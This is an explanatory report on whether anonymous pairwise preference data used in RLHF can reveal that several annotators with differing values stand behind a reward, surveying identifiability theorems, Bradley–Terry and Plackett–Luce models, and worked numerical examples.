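# Can annotator disagreement reveal that a reward comes from several people?

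## What does it mean for several people to stand behind one reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Annotators, usually paid contractors, choose the better of two outputs. A developer fits a numerical reward to many thousands of these choices and then trains the system to produce outputs that get a high reward. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than define one, such as writing a helpful answer or making a simulated robot do a backflip.

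Annotators often disagree. They may be making errors in applying one shared standard, as the usual procedure assumes, or they may each be applying their own, and it is not obvious that a learner could distinguish these cases from the choices it receives. The distinction matters to developers because errors should be averaged out, while lasting differences may require a separate model for each group. It also matters for safety. Some proposals aim for an AI system that does not model humans at all, so that it would be less able to manipulate them, and a reward that reveals the people behind it would work against that aim.

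In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to large neural networks. They trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long, using between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. ChatGPT later made the method famous. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is now one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Another part rewards the model for answers that a program can verify, where annotators' tastes play no direct role. RLHF mostly shapes style and tone, and people's tastes in these differ.

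### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Annotators then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives between six pairwise comparisons (for four outputs) and 36 (for nine).

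The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. In the last step, they trained the policy, the system that writes the outputs. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and training shifts the policy towards outputs with higher scores. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from where it started.

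The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the choices to the numbers. It assumes that every output has a reward r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a reward of 1.4 and B a reward of 1.0. The difference is 0.4, and the formula gives A about a 60% chance of winning. Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate one player's chance of beating another from the difference in their points.

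To fit a reward model, training adjusts the rewards until the formula makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the predictions, so only the differences between rewards matter.

This formula has only one reward function, so it treats disagreement as a sign of how close two outputs are in reward. A 60/40 split means the rewards are close, and a 95/5 split means they are far apart. When annotators split because they want different things, the reward model therefore records a small difference in quality. Christiano and colleagues added a second source of disagreement, a fixed 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95% however far apart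 the rewards are. But this still models one fallible judge, and their equations refer to "the human" in the singular, although contractors made the comparisons.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities, relative to those of the model the policy started from.

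### What could lie behind a 60/40 split

Suppose a developer collects a hundred answers to the same comparison, and 60 favour A. (This is mostly a thought experiment; most of the InstructGPT comparisons went to a single annotator to save money.) Quite different groups of people could have produced that result.

The annotators could all share one standard and apply it with noise. Each slightly prefers A but would choose it only about 60% of the time over many attempts, because their attention slips or the difference is too slight to judge reliably. The Bradley–Terry model describes this situation, and a reward difference of 0.4 is accurate for each annotator.

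The hundred answers could also come from one person whose standards shift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift, a change in someone's labels over time, separately from ordinary label noise, and gives calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedy. Standards can also shift much faster than "drift" suggests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research finding that people often form a preference only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the paper identifies an annotator who scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could pass for balanced or for evasive, and the annotator may have seen it each way in turn. Variation like this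 has a cause, so someone who knew which consideration was on the annotator's mind could predict the score, which would be impossible with pure noise.

In the case this report's title refers to, 60 annotators always choose A and 40 always choose B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) formalises this with annotator types, which are groups whose members share a reward function that differs from other groups'. Suppose the reward difference between A and B is +5 for the majority and −5 for the minority. Every annotator then picks their favourite more than 99% of the time, and the pooled answers still split 60/40. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives a reward difference of 0.4, which matches neither group's.

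Finally, perhaps neither answer is better. Suppose 20 annotators firmly prefer A and the other 80 have no preference, but the interface forces them to pick one. If those 80 divide evenly, the total is again 60/40. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) groups ties, refusals, abstentions and incomparable options together as responses that a forced choice hides.

Christiano and colleagues let people answer "equally good" or "unable to compare", but they left the "unable to compare" answers out of their database and recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip. Two ties therefore have the same effect on the training loss as two annotators who choose opposite clips.

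Some questions give an annotator nothing to have an opinion about. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting from the chatbot, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Other questions can be read in several ways, and each annotator consistently answers a different version of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable.

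This last example shows why it is hard to infer values from disagreement. Persistent disagreement comes from stable differences between people, and would remain even if every annotator answered the same question many times. Annotators with opposed values produce it, but so do annotators who want the same things and read the instructions differently. Saravanan and colleagues state that measuring persistent disagreement does not show which of these causes it. Ghafouri and colleagues add that consistency checks cannot separate the two either, and suggest other tools, such as interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria. The distinction matters to developers because different values may justify personalised models, while different readings of "helpful" mostly justify better instructions. So even firm evidence that several people stand behind a reward would not show that they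 have different values.

Real datasets surely contain a mixture of all these. Researchers in natural language processing have argued since at least 2015 that disagreement can reflect ambiguity, interpretation and plural values as well as mistakes (*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews this work). The proportions are much harder to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases from PRISM in which the same annotator had rated an identical prompt and answer more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, four to errors in doing the task, and one to a genuine view that had not yet settled. I would not rely on those shares, since the sample is small and contains only cases where the scores differed. Separating "no opinion" from "made up on the spot" also requires a judgment about whether the content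 gives anyone a reason to prefer anything.

We can learn even less from overall agreement rates. The annotators who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They would agree that often if every comparison split them about 84 to 16, or if 55% of comparisons split them evenly and the rest were unanimous. We also can't tell from the rate whether the same people repeatedly take the same side. The researchers had picked the annotators partly for agreeing with them, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, all of which should reduce differences between people before any data exist. But screening can't fully explain the agreement, because a separate group of annotators who had skipped the screening test agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time.

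### Three learners that receive different things

Whether a learner could tell that several people stand behind its reward depends on the evidence it receives. That evidence is very different for a model with linked answers, a model with anonymous answers and a policy with only a score, so the conclusion is different for each.

Linked answers are judgments marked, by name or otherwise, to show which ones came from the same person. A model given linked answers can learn that whoever chose the long summary in one comparison also did so in the next ten. It can also compare how much people differ from each other with how much each person's own answers vary, which distinguishes a divided group from one whose members are each inconsistent. Stable differences between people are therefore visible in linked answers, although their cause may stay unclear.

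Anonymous data have no such marks. Pukdee and colleagues describe the typical dataset as a list of triplets, each containing a prompt, the preferred output and the rejected output. The triplets don't identify the annotator. Reward models ordinarily learn from records like these, and so do policies trained with direct preference optimisation. For a single comparison, every group described above produces the same tally of 60 to 40, so a learner with only that tally cannot tell the groups apart. It is harder to say whether thousands of different comparisons, taken together, would identify the group.

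Answers can be linked even when the data doesn't name the annotator. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the comparisons from each ranking task together in training, up to 36 at a time, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them. Those comparisons were linked because they all came from one annotator. The loss function applied the same reward function to all of them, so it didn't use the link to model the annotator.

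A policy that trains against a reward model writes an output and gets back a single number. The reward model has already merged the annotators' choices, much like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives. If 60 people preferred one output and 40 preferred another, the policy gets two scores that differ by 0.4, just as it would if 100 people had each been slightly unsure. It never receives two conflicting answers to the same question. If such a policy does represent its annotators as several people, it must have learned this from patterns in the scores across many outputs, or from what the underlying language model had already learned from text about people and how they judge.

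## Can anonymous comparisons distinguish many people from one uncertain person?

Annotators may split evenly between outputs A and B because everyone is undecided and picks at random, or because half always choose A and the other half always choose B. In both cases, the next answer has a 50% chance of being A, whatever the earlier answers were.

This assumes that each answer comes from a newly drawn annotator. If a developer asked the same hundred people the question twice, a group with fixed but differing preferences would give the same total both times, while people answering at random would usually give different totals. Preference datasets rarely contain such repeated polls.

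### Three unknowns and one observable number

Saravanan and colleagues generalized this example into a theorem. In their model, an annotator comparing A and B may prefer A, prefer B or have no answer, as with a tie or a refusal. Each annotator has a stable lean, m, equal to their chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B. The lean is 1 for someone who always prefers A, −1 for someone who always prefers B, and 0 for someone who tosses a coin. Each annotator also has some chance, a, of having no answer. If they have to choose anyway, they toss a fair coin.

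Three quantities then describe how a population responds to a question:

- μ, the aggregate preference, is the average lean across annotators.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean across annotators. It is 0 if everyone leans the same way by the same amount, and 1 if the population divides firmly in half.
- α, the non-binary mass, is the average chance of having no answer.

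Anonymous forced choices reveal only the share of answers that favour A, which equals (1 + μ)/2. A 60/40 split therefore means that μ is 0.2. More answers make that estimate more precise, but all they reveal about τ and α is that

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Every combination of τ and α within these limits is possible, and every one of them produces exactly the same data. For a 60/40 split, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ anything from 0 to 0.96 − α. Three of the groups described in the previous section fall at very different places in this region:

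| Population | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 20% always choose A and 80% have no preference | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The region shrinks to a single point only when the answers are unanimous (μ = 1), in which case both α and τ must be 0. If there is any disagreement, we can't identify its cause from the answers.

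The limits follow from |m| ≤ 1 − a, which holds for each annotator because the size of their lean cannot exceed their chance of having a preference. Averaging over annotators gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is never larger than |m|, so the average of m² is also at most 1 − α. The variance is the average of m² minus μ², so it is at most 1 − α − μ², which gives the limit on τ.

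The paper shows that every value of τ within the limits can occur by constructing populations that have them. Identical annotators, each with lean μ and a chance α of having no answer, give a τ of 0. The highest possible τ comes from three groups: a share (1 − α + μ)/2 who always prefer A, a share α who never have an answer, and a share (1 − α − μ)/2 who always prefer B. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives any τ in between without changing μ or α.

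Asking more questions doesn't help, because the model doesn't restrict how a person's preferences on different questions relate to each other. Whatever the real population is like, a single annotator who answered each question at random, choosing each output exactly as often as the crowd does, would match the crowd's anonymous data on every question. Anonymous data therefore can't prove that several people gave the answers unless the learner already assumes something about how one person behaves.

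No test can reliably distinguish a population of coin-tossers from a population divided in half, because both produce the same data. Any test therefore returns "divided" with the same probability, p, in both cases. It is wrong with probability p if the annotators are coin-tossers, and with probability 1 − p if they are divided. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, however many answers the learner has. Likewise, if a developer should average out the disagreement in one case and build separate models in the other, no rule based on these data can be right more than half the time in both.

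The theorem is about the worst case. A developer with good reason to think that most even splits come from firmly divided groups could guess "divided" every time and usually be right, but the comparisons would have contributed nothing to that guess. The theorem may also overstate what anonymous data can reveal in practice. If real annotators without a preference tend to click the output on the left, for instance, the share of answers for A would depend on that habit as well as on μ, and the learner could not recover even μ.

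The paper appeared at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and its experiments use only synthetic data. In one, the researchers simulated three kinds of question, for which the right response was to average out the disagreement, to personalise, or to ask further. All three kinds had the same set of values of μ. With 512 anonymous answers per question, a rule that used only those answers did little better than chance at choosing the right response. Since the researchers generated the data from the constructions in their own proofs, this result mostly confirms the algebra. The theorem doesn't depend on the experiments, and its proof is short enough to check by hand. Neither the proof nor the experiments show how often real annotators are firmly divided.

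### Why the average reward is also out of reach

The theorem allows annotators to behave in any way, whereas Shirali and colleagues assume that, within each annotator type, a smooth formula such as Bradley–Terry turns differences in reward into choices. They argue that a single policy serving everyone should maximise the average reward across annotators. Their Proposition 5.1 states that, despite this restriction on behaviour, no method can learn from anonymous data even how this average ranks the outputs.

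One of their examples, used to criticise direct preference optimisation, shows why. For 90% of annotators, output B is slightly better than output A, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The other 10% find B offensive and give it −10, against 0.5 for A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, about 56% of the pooled answers favour B. A population in which everyone agrees that B is better by 0.24 would produce the same share, even though A has the higher average reward in the divided population, by 0.5 to −0.1. A's average is higher because the minority objects so strongly, but the strength of their objection barely affects the choices. The formula is almost flat at large reward differences, so someone who prefers A by ten points makes nearly the same choices as someone who prefers it by five.

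To meet the proposition's standard for success, a method only has to beat random guessing by some fixed margin, but it must do so for every population, and the number of comparisons it needs may depend only on that margin and the average rewards. The simplest of the paper's proofs uses dilution. Take any population, multiply all its rewards by 100, and add indifferent annotators until the original members make up 1% of the total. Each output's average reward stays the same, but 99% of the answers are now coin tosses. With larger multipliers, the answers get arbitrarily close to an even split, whichever ranking the average reward gives. A successful method would therefore have to return each possible ranking with better than chance probability from the same coin tosses, which is impossible because those probabilities would add up to more than 1.

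Others had proved narrower versions of this result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved it for two outputs and two types of annotator who always choose the output with the higher reward. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended the result to annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and Shirali and colleagues proved a version for any continuous formula.

Their Proposition 5.2 bears more directly on whether a learner can detect several people, because it concerns how much the types differ. The variance, across annotators, of the difference in reward between two given outputs measures how far apart the types are. The proposition states that no M-estimator can reliably recover this variance from anonymous data. An M-estimator picks the value that gives the lowest total loss over the data, as most machine learning methods do in practice. With unlimited data, the only feature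 of the population that affects the total loss is the share of annotators who choose each output. Two populations with the same shares but different variances therefore lead to the same estimate.

Unlike Proposition 5.1, this result covers only one class of methods. Shirali and colleagues also leave open the possibility that unsupervised methods could identify annotator types from anonymous data under additional assumptions, for instance about mixtures of Bradley–Terry annotators.

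### What anonymous data can rule out

Anonymous data are still useful. Pukdee and colleagues show that the information about preferences in a set of comparisons is the probability, for each pair of outputs, that one beats the other, regardless of how the data arose. A learner with unlimited anonymous comparisons would know this probability for every pair. One probability fits many explanations, but several together can rule some of them out.

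One shared reward with Bradley–Terry noise is the easiest explanation to contradict. Under this model, the odds that a beats c equal the odds that a beats b times the odds that b beats c. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, then a must beat c 88% of the time. If a beat c only 75% of the time, no single reward with this noise would fit these win rates. Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition, which is that each output can be assigned a positive number so that the odds in each pair equal the ratio of the two numbers.

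People with different rankings can violate this condition severely. Suppose a third of annotators rank three outputs a, b, c from best to worst, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. They would choose as follows:

| Ranking | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | b | a |
| b, c, a | b | b | c |
| c, a, b | a | c | c |
| Share of the majority | 2/3 for a | 2/3 for b | 2/3 for c |

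If two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, then no score can reproduce these majorities, because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a. This cycle of majorities is called the Condorcet paradox.

Ordinary training does not reveal the contradiction. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the reward whose predictions come closest to the observed probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If all three pairs appear equally often, the closest fit gives a, b and c the same reward and predicts a 50/50 split for each pair. A learner would have to check the table or the model's errors to detect the contradiction.

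A single annotator could also produce such a cycle. Someone might care about accuracy, brevity and tone, and judge each pair by whichever of these comes to mind. Suppose the outputs rank a, b, c for accuracy; b, c, a for brevity; and c, a, b for tone. If each consideration comes to mind a third of the time, this annotator prefers a to b, b to c and c to a in two thirds of cases each, exactly like the three groups, so anonymous data would be the same for both. Linking each annotator's answers would distinguish them, because someone who switched afresh for every question would give circular answers to a third of such triples, while members of the three groups never would.

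### The triangle condition

The table can still exclude something broader than a single fixed reward. Take any ranking of three outputs and consider the statements "a is above b", "b is above c" and "c is above a". They can't all be true, because the ranking would then go round in a circle. So each ranking makes at most two of them true. Averaging over any mixture of rankings gives

p(a over b) + p(b over c) + p(c over a) ≤ 2

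The three groups in the example reach the limit exactly, since three times 2/3 is 2. If annotators instead chose a over b, b over c and c over a every time, the sum would be 3, which no population of people with consistent rankings could produce. Such a population also couldn't produce three majorities of 80%, because they add up to 2.4.

Ordinary noise can't make a population exceed the limit. A Bradley–Terry choice is equivalent to adding a random amount to each output's reward and taking the higher total, which in effect uses a slightly different ranking each time. Random clicks pull each probability towards 50% and the sum towards 1.5.

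A fixed cycle can arise only if annotators judge different pairs in different ways. Suppose a is the shortest and least accurate of three answers, c is the longest and most accurate, and b is in between. An annotator chooses the shorter answer unless the other is clearly more accurate. The annotator may then choose a over b and b over c, because each pair is close in accuracy, but c over a, because that gap is obvious. If every annotator followed this rule, they would all agree, and the table would still contain a perfect cycle.

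The triangle condition doesn't distinguish one person from many. If the table violates the condition, neither a crowd with consistent rankings nor one person switching among such rankings could have produced it. If the table satisfies the condition for every three outputs, and there are at most five outputs, both explanations remain possible. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives this limit of five. Larger sets must satisfy further conditions, but these apply equally to both explanations.

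### One model with two readings

Psychologists and economists encountered this ambiguity decades before anyone trained a reward model. Their model assigns a probability to each ranking in a list, and every choice follows a ranking drawn with those probabilities. In a commentary on another team's paper, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) trace the model to *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959). It is one of the random utility models, in which the value someone places on an option varies by chance.

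The mathematics is the same whether the probabilities describe a population or one person. If a ranking has a probability of one third, a third of the population may hold it permanently, or one person may hold it a third of the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober start from the second reading. They quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who observed in 1969 that people often choose differently when offered the same two options repeatedly, and suggested that this reflects "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process". The benchmark paper on language models also applies the model to a single decision-maker, which may be a human, an animal or a language model.

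*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) argues that cyclic majorities in one person's repeated choices don't show that the person has circular preferences, because someone who switches among consistent rankings can produce such majorities too. It reports that the data from many experiments designed to catch people in circular preferences are compatible with mixtures of consistent rankings. One person with changing standards is therefore a serious alternative to a crowd as an explanation for cycles in preference data.

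Cycles are hard to look for in a typical preference dataset. Estimating the three probabilities in a triangle takes many independent answers to each of three comparisons among the same outputs. In the InstructGPT data, most prompts had only one annotator's ranking, which can't contain a cycle. A learner trained on such data would have to pool comparisons from different prompts and decide which outputs are similar enough to treat as the same.

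## What can anonymous data show under stronger assumptions or with richer questions?

The impossibility results for anonymous data assume very little about how one annotator's answers to different questions are related. A learner can infer more if it assumes that every annotator follows a particular formula, because the answers to one comparison then constrain the answers to others. A developer can also ask annotators for more than a choice between two outputs.

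### Mixing Bradley–Terry annotators

Suppose two annotators both follow the Bradley–Terry model. One has rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for outputs a, b and c, so they prefer a to b 88% of the time, b to c 88% of the time, and a to c 98% of the time. The other is indifferent and picks at random. If each gives half of the answers, the pooled probabilities are 69.0% for a over b, 69.0% for b over c and 74.1% for a over c.

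No single Bradley–Terry annotator could produce these numbers. A chance of 0.690 means odds of 2.23 to 1. Under the model, the odds that a beats c are the odds that a beats b multiplied by the odds that b beats c. That gives 4.97 to 1, or a chance of 0.833. Pooling averages probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry rule multiplies odds, so a mixture of Bradley–Terry annotators is not usually Bradley–Terry. The gap between 0.833 and the pooled chance is big enough to find in practice, since about 190 independent answers to each of the three comparisons would make it twice its standard error.

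But the gap doesn't show that two people gave the answers. One person with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 who guesses half the time would produce the same three numbers. Christiano and colleagues' model assumes that 10% of answers are random, and this breaks the Bradley–Terry rule in the same way.

A weaker test allows for other kinds of noise. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that give each output one score but use different formulas to turn score differences into choice probabilities. They all satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The pooled numbers above pass this test, since 0.741 is more than 0.690, so they give no reason to reject a single reward if the noise formula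 is unknown. Data that failed the test would rule out the whole family, but one person who switches between standards could still have produced them.

The same table also fits a more worrying population, in which 75% of annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and the other 25% have the reverse, 0, 2 and 4, and so strongly prefer c to a. Each reversed annotator cancels out one of the majority, because together the two split evenly on every comparison, as two indifferent people would. The pairwise chances are therefore the same as if half the population had rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and the other half were indifferent, which again gives 0.690, 0.690 and 0.741. Comparing more outputs in pairs wouldn't help, because the cancellation works for every pair.

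### When pairs are enough

These examples are exceptions. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a population with two annotator types, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. They proved that, with five or more outputs and unlimited anonymous answers to every pair, almost all such mixtures can be uniquely identified from the answers, apart from swapping the two types' labels. This holds even when the learner doesn't know how common each type is.

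Four outputs are too few because they leave more unknowns than equations. Only differences in reward matter, so each of the two types has three unknown rewards. The share of the first type brings the total to seven unknowns, but four outputs form only six pairs, each giving one equation. With five outputs, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to verify, for one particular mixture of types with five outputs, that no other mixture gives the same comparison probabilities. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to almost every other mixture.

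*Generic* identifiability means identifiability for "almost every" combination of rewards and shares. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of all possible combinations, so numbers drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have no chance of producing one. The paper calls the exceptions pathological, but assuming they won't arise, as it suggests practitioners might, seems too optimistic for preference data. Annotators who don't care about a question are common, and the half-indifferent population above is an exception for any number of outputs.

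Populations close to an exception are identifiable in theory but may need an enormous amount of data. Suppose 51% of annotators have one set of rewards and 49% have exactly the opposite. Every comparison splits between 49/51 and 51/49. Distinguishing a 51% share from an even split at two standard errors takes about 10,000 answers to that one comparison, and this would only show that the annotators aren't all choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues leave open how many comparisons a method would need.

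Still, the theorem shows that anonymous comparisons can reveal disagreement in values under some conditions. Outside the exceptions, no single Bradley–Terry annotator could imitate a population of two types. A learner that knew that every person's noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula could therefore conclude that the comparisons came from more than one person. Without that knowledge, the two reward functions it recovers could belong to one person in two moods.

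The result covers only two types. For three types, the same counting argument requires at least seven outputs, which give 21 pairs for 20 unknowns. The InstructGPT data fall far short of this because most prompts had only one annotator.

### Longer rankings

In the setting that Zhang and colleagues studied, every comparison may come from a different person. A ranking contains more information, because all of the comparisons in it come from one person. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, illustrate the difference with two populations of annotators who rank four outputs without errors:

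| Population | Half of annotators | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Second | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

Both populations split evenly on A against B and on C against D, and everyone ranks A and B above C and D. They differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Rankings of all four outputs show this difference, but rankings of only two or three can't.

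This example relies on the groups being equal in size. If the group in the middle column made up 60% of each population, A would beat B 60% of the time in both, but C would beat D 60% of the time in the first and 40% in the second. Pairwise comparisons alone would then distinguish the two populations. But results of 60% for both comparisons would show that the two preferences go together only if there were known to be just two types. If there could be four, a population in which the preferences are unrelated would fit equally well.

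Researchers often model noisy rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two outputs to any number. The annotator first picks a favourite, choosing each output with probability proportional to the exponential of that output's reward, then picks from the remaining outputs in the same way until none are left.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that if k types rank at most 2k − 1 outputs, some different mixtures give every ranking the same probability. Two types therefore need at least four outputs, which the paper shows are enough, and five types need at least ten. These minimums are for strict identifiability, which requires every mixture to be identifiable. Generic identifiability, which requires only that almost all mixtures be identifiable, is much easier to achieve. With six or more outputs, it holds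 if the number of types is at most the factorial of ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋, where m is the number of outputs and the brackets mean rounding down. Eight outputs allow up to six types, so mixtures of five types over eight outputs are generically but not strictly identifiable. The counterexamples in the proof are special populations in which each type gives the same reward to every output but one.

The distinction matters when people name the types a model finds. Zhao and colleagues discuss earlier work that fitted four types to votes for five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Five candidates are too few for four types under the strict result, and the generic result doesn't cover this case either, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

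Li and colleagues tested the effect of ranking length with simulated data. They gave each output k scores, one for each type, and trained a small language model to sort rankings by the type that produced them. With three or four types, the model did no better than guessing on pairs, but it recovered the types from rankings of more than 2k outputs. However, sorting individual answers is harder than finding out which types exist, because a choice between two outputs has only two possible results. Even a learner that knew the reward functions of four equally common types could match at most half of the pairwise answers to the right type. The model did worse than that, so it had probably failed to learn the types too, but the test can't show whether it failed because pairs can't identify the types or because of the training method.

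The paper reports large improvements on real text, which also need careful interpretation. In the first dataset, each ranking orders four responses by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness, and each criterion is treated as a type. MoPLEx matched 71% of rankings to the right criterion, while three existing methods for pairwise data matched about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The second dataset contains single pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles, and MoPLEx identified the right profile 57% of the time. If the profiles were equally common, one choice between two outputs could identify the right one at most 17% of the time. Unless a few profiles dominate the data, most of MoPLEx's accuracy must therefore come from differences in the prompts or responses that go with each profile, so it wouldn't show that the method had discovered different preferences.

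MoPLEx also lengthens short rankings by generating new responses and placing them below those the annotators ranked. The paper proves that longer rankings can make the types identifiable, but the proof applies to annotators who choose their favourites from the enlarged set. In practice, no annotator sees the new responses, so these responses can't add information about what the annotators want.

### One choice among three

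Slightly changing the question put to annotators can provide information that asking about more pairs cannot. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) consider annotators who care about the same known features of an output, such as relevance and style, but weight them differently. The reward is the weighted sum of the features. Each annotator answers one question, the number of annotators is unlimited, and the learner tries to recover how the weights vary across the population.

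Anonymous comparisons between pairs of outputs are not enough to identify annotators' weights. Suppose half of annotators have a list of weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. If the first group prefers one output to another with probability p, the second group does so with probability 1 − p. Every comparison therefore splits evenly whatever β is, so we can't infer β from the answers.

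When annotators instead choose the best of three outputs, the distribution of weights becomes identifiable. The paper takes this result from a 2012 theorem in econometrics by Fox and colleagues, which has four conditions:

- Annotators choose among at least three outputs.
- Very extreme weights are rare enough that the averages of their powers determine the distribution. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this.
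- The features vary freely in every direction around zero, so that the questions can separate a taste for one feature from a taste for another.
- The weights are independent of the features, meaning that the outputs people see don't depend on what they prefer.

The earlier populations show how a third option helps. If annotators choose among a, b and c by the Plackett–Luce rule, the results are:

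| Population | Chooses a | Chooses b | Chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with rewards 4, 2, 0 and half indifferent | 60.0% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| 75% with rewards 4, 2, 0 and 25% with 0, 2, 4 | 65.4% | 11.7% | 22.9% |
| One person with rewards 4, 2, 0 who guesses half the time | 60.0% | 22.5% | 17.5% |

All three cases give identical results when annotators compare options in pairs. Offering three options at once distinguishes opposed tastes from indifference, because b is nobody's favourite in the population with opposed tastes, while indifferent annotators choose it a third of the time. Someone who chooses a ranks it above both b and c, so the answer contains two comparisons from the same person. However, the person who guesses half the time still gives the same results as the half-indifferent population, so a choice among three can't show how many people are involved.

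Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated annotators with personalities made from five traits. Two of the three personalities were exact opposites, and each annotator answered once. The researchers then used an algorithm that trains a separate policy for each inferred type, and measured how often the best-matching policy predicted a type's choices:

| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
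|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Training with the true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Offering three options instead of two helped with the opposed personalities, where pairs fail in theory, but the results remained far below those from training with known types. Part of the improvement may also come from a choice among three containing more information than a choice between two. Identifiability guarantees only that unlimited data would contain the answer, not that a practical algorithm will find it.

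The independence condition may be hard to meet outside an experiment. Chatbot users write their own prompts, and someone who wants emotional support will ask different questions from someone who wants help with code. A developer could satisfy the condition by assigning prompts and responses to annotators at random.

### Why the theorems seem to disagree

The results for pairs and for rankings appear to conflict, but they concern different problems:

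| Source | Each answer | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A choice between two of at least five outputs | Two types, with a separate reward for every output | Generically identifiable |
| Zhao and colleagues | A ranking of all m outputs | k types, with a separate reward for every output | Not strictly identifiable if m ≤ 2k − 1 |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | A choice between two outputs | Any mixture of linear rewards | Not identifiable |
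| Fox and colleagues | A choice among three outputs | Any mixture of linear rewards | Identifiable under the conditions above |

Pairs are enough for Zhang and colleagues because their theorem limits the population to two types and permits exceptions, such as the population with weights β and −β in equal numbers. Chidambaram and colleagues want a guarantee for every population, including ones in which tastes vary continuously, so a single counterexample rules that guarantee out.

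Under linear rewards, three options per question can be enough for any number of types, whereas Zhao and colleagues require at least 2k outputs for k types. The difference comes from shared features. If every output has its own reward, each extra type adds a new unknown for nearly every output, and the only evidence comes from a fixed list of outputs. With shared features, questions about poems and tax law both provide evidence about the same few weights, so an unlimited supply of different questions with few options can make up for the lack of questions with many.

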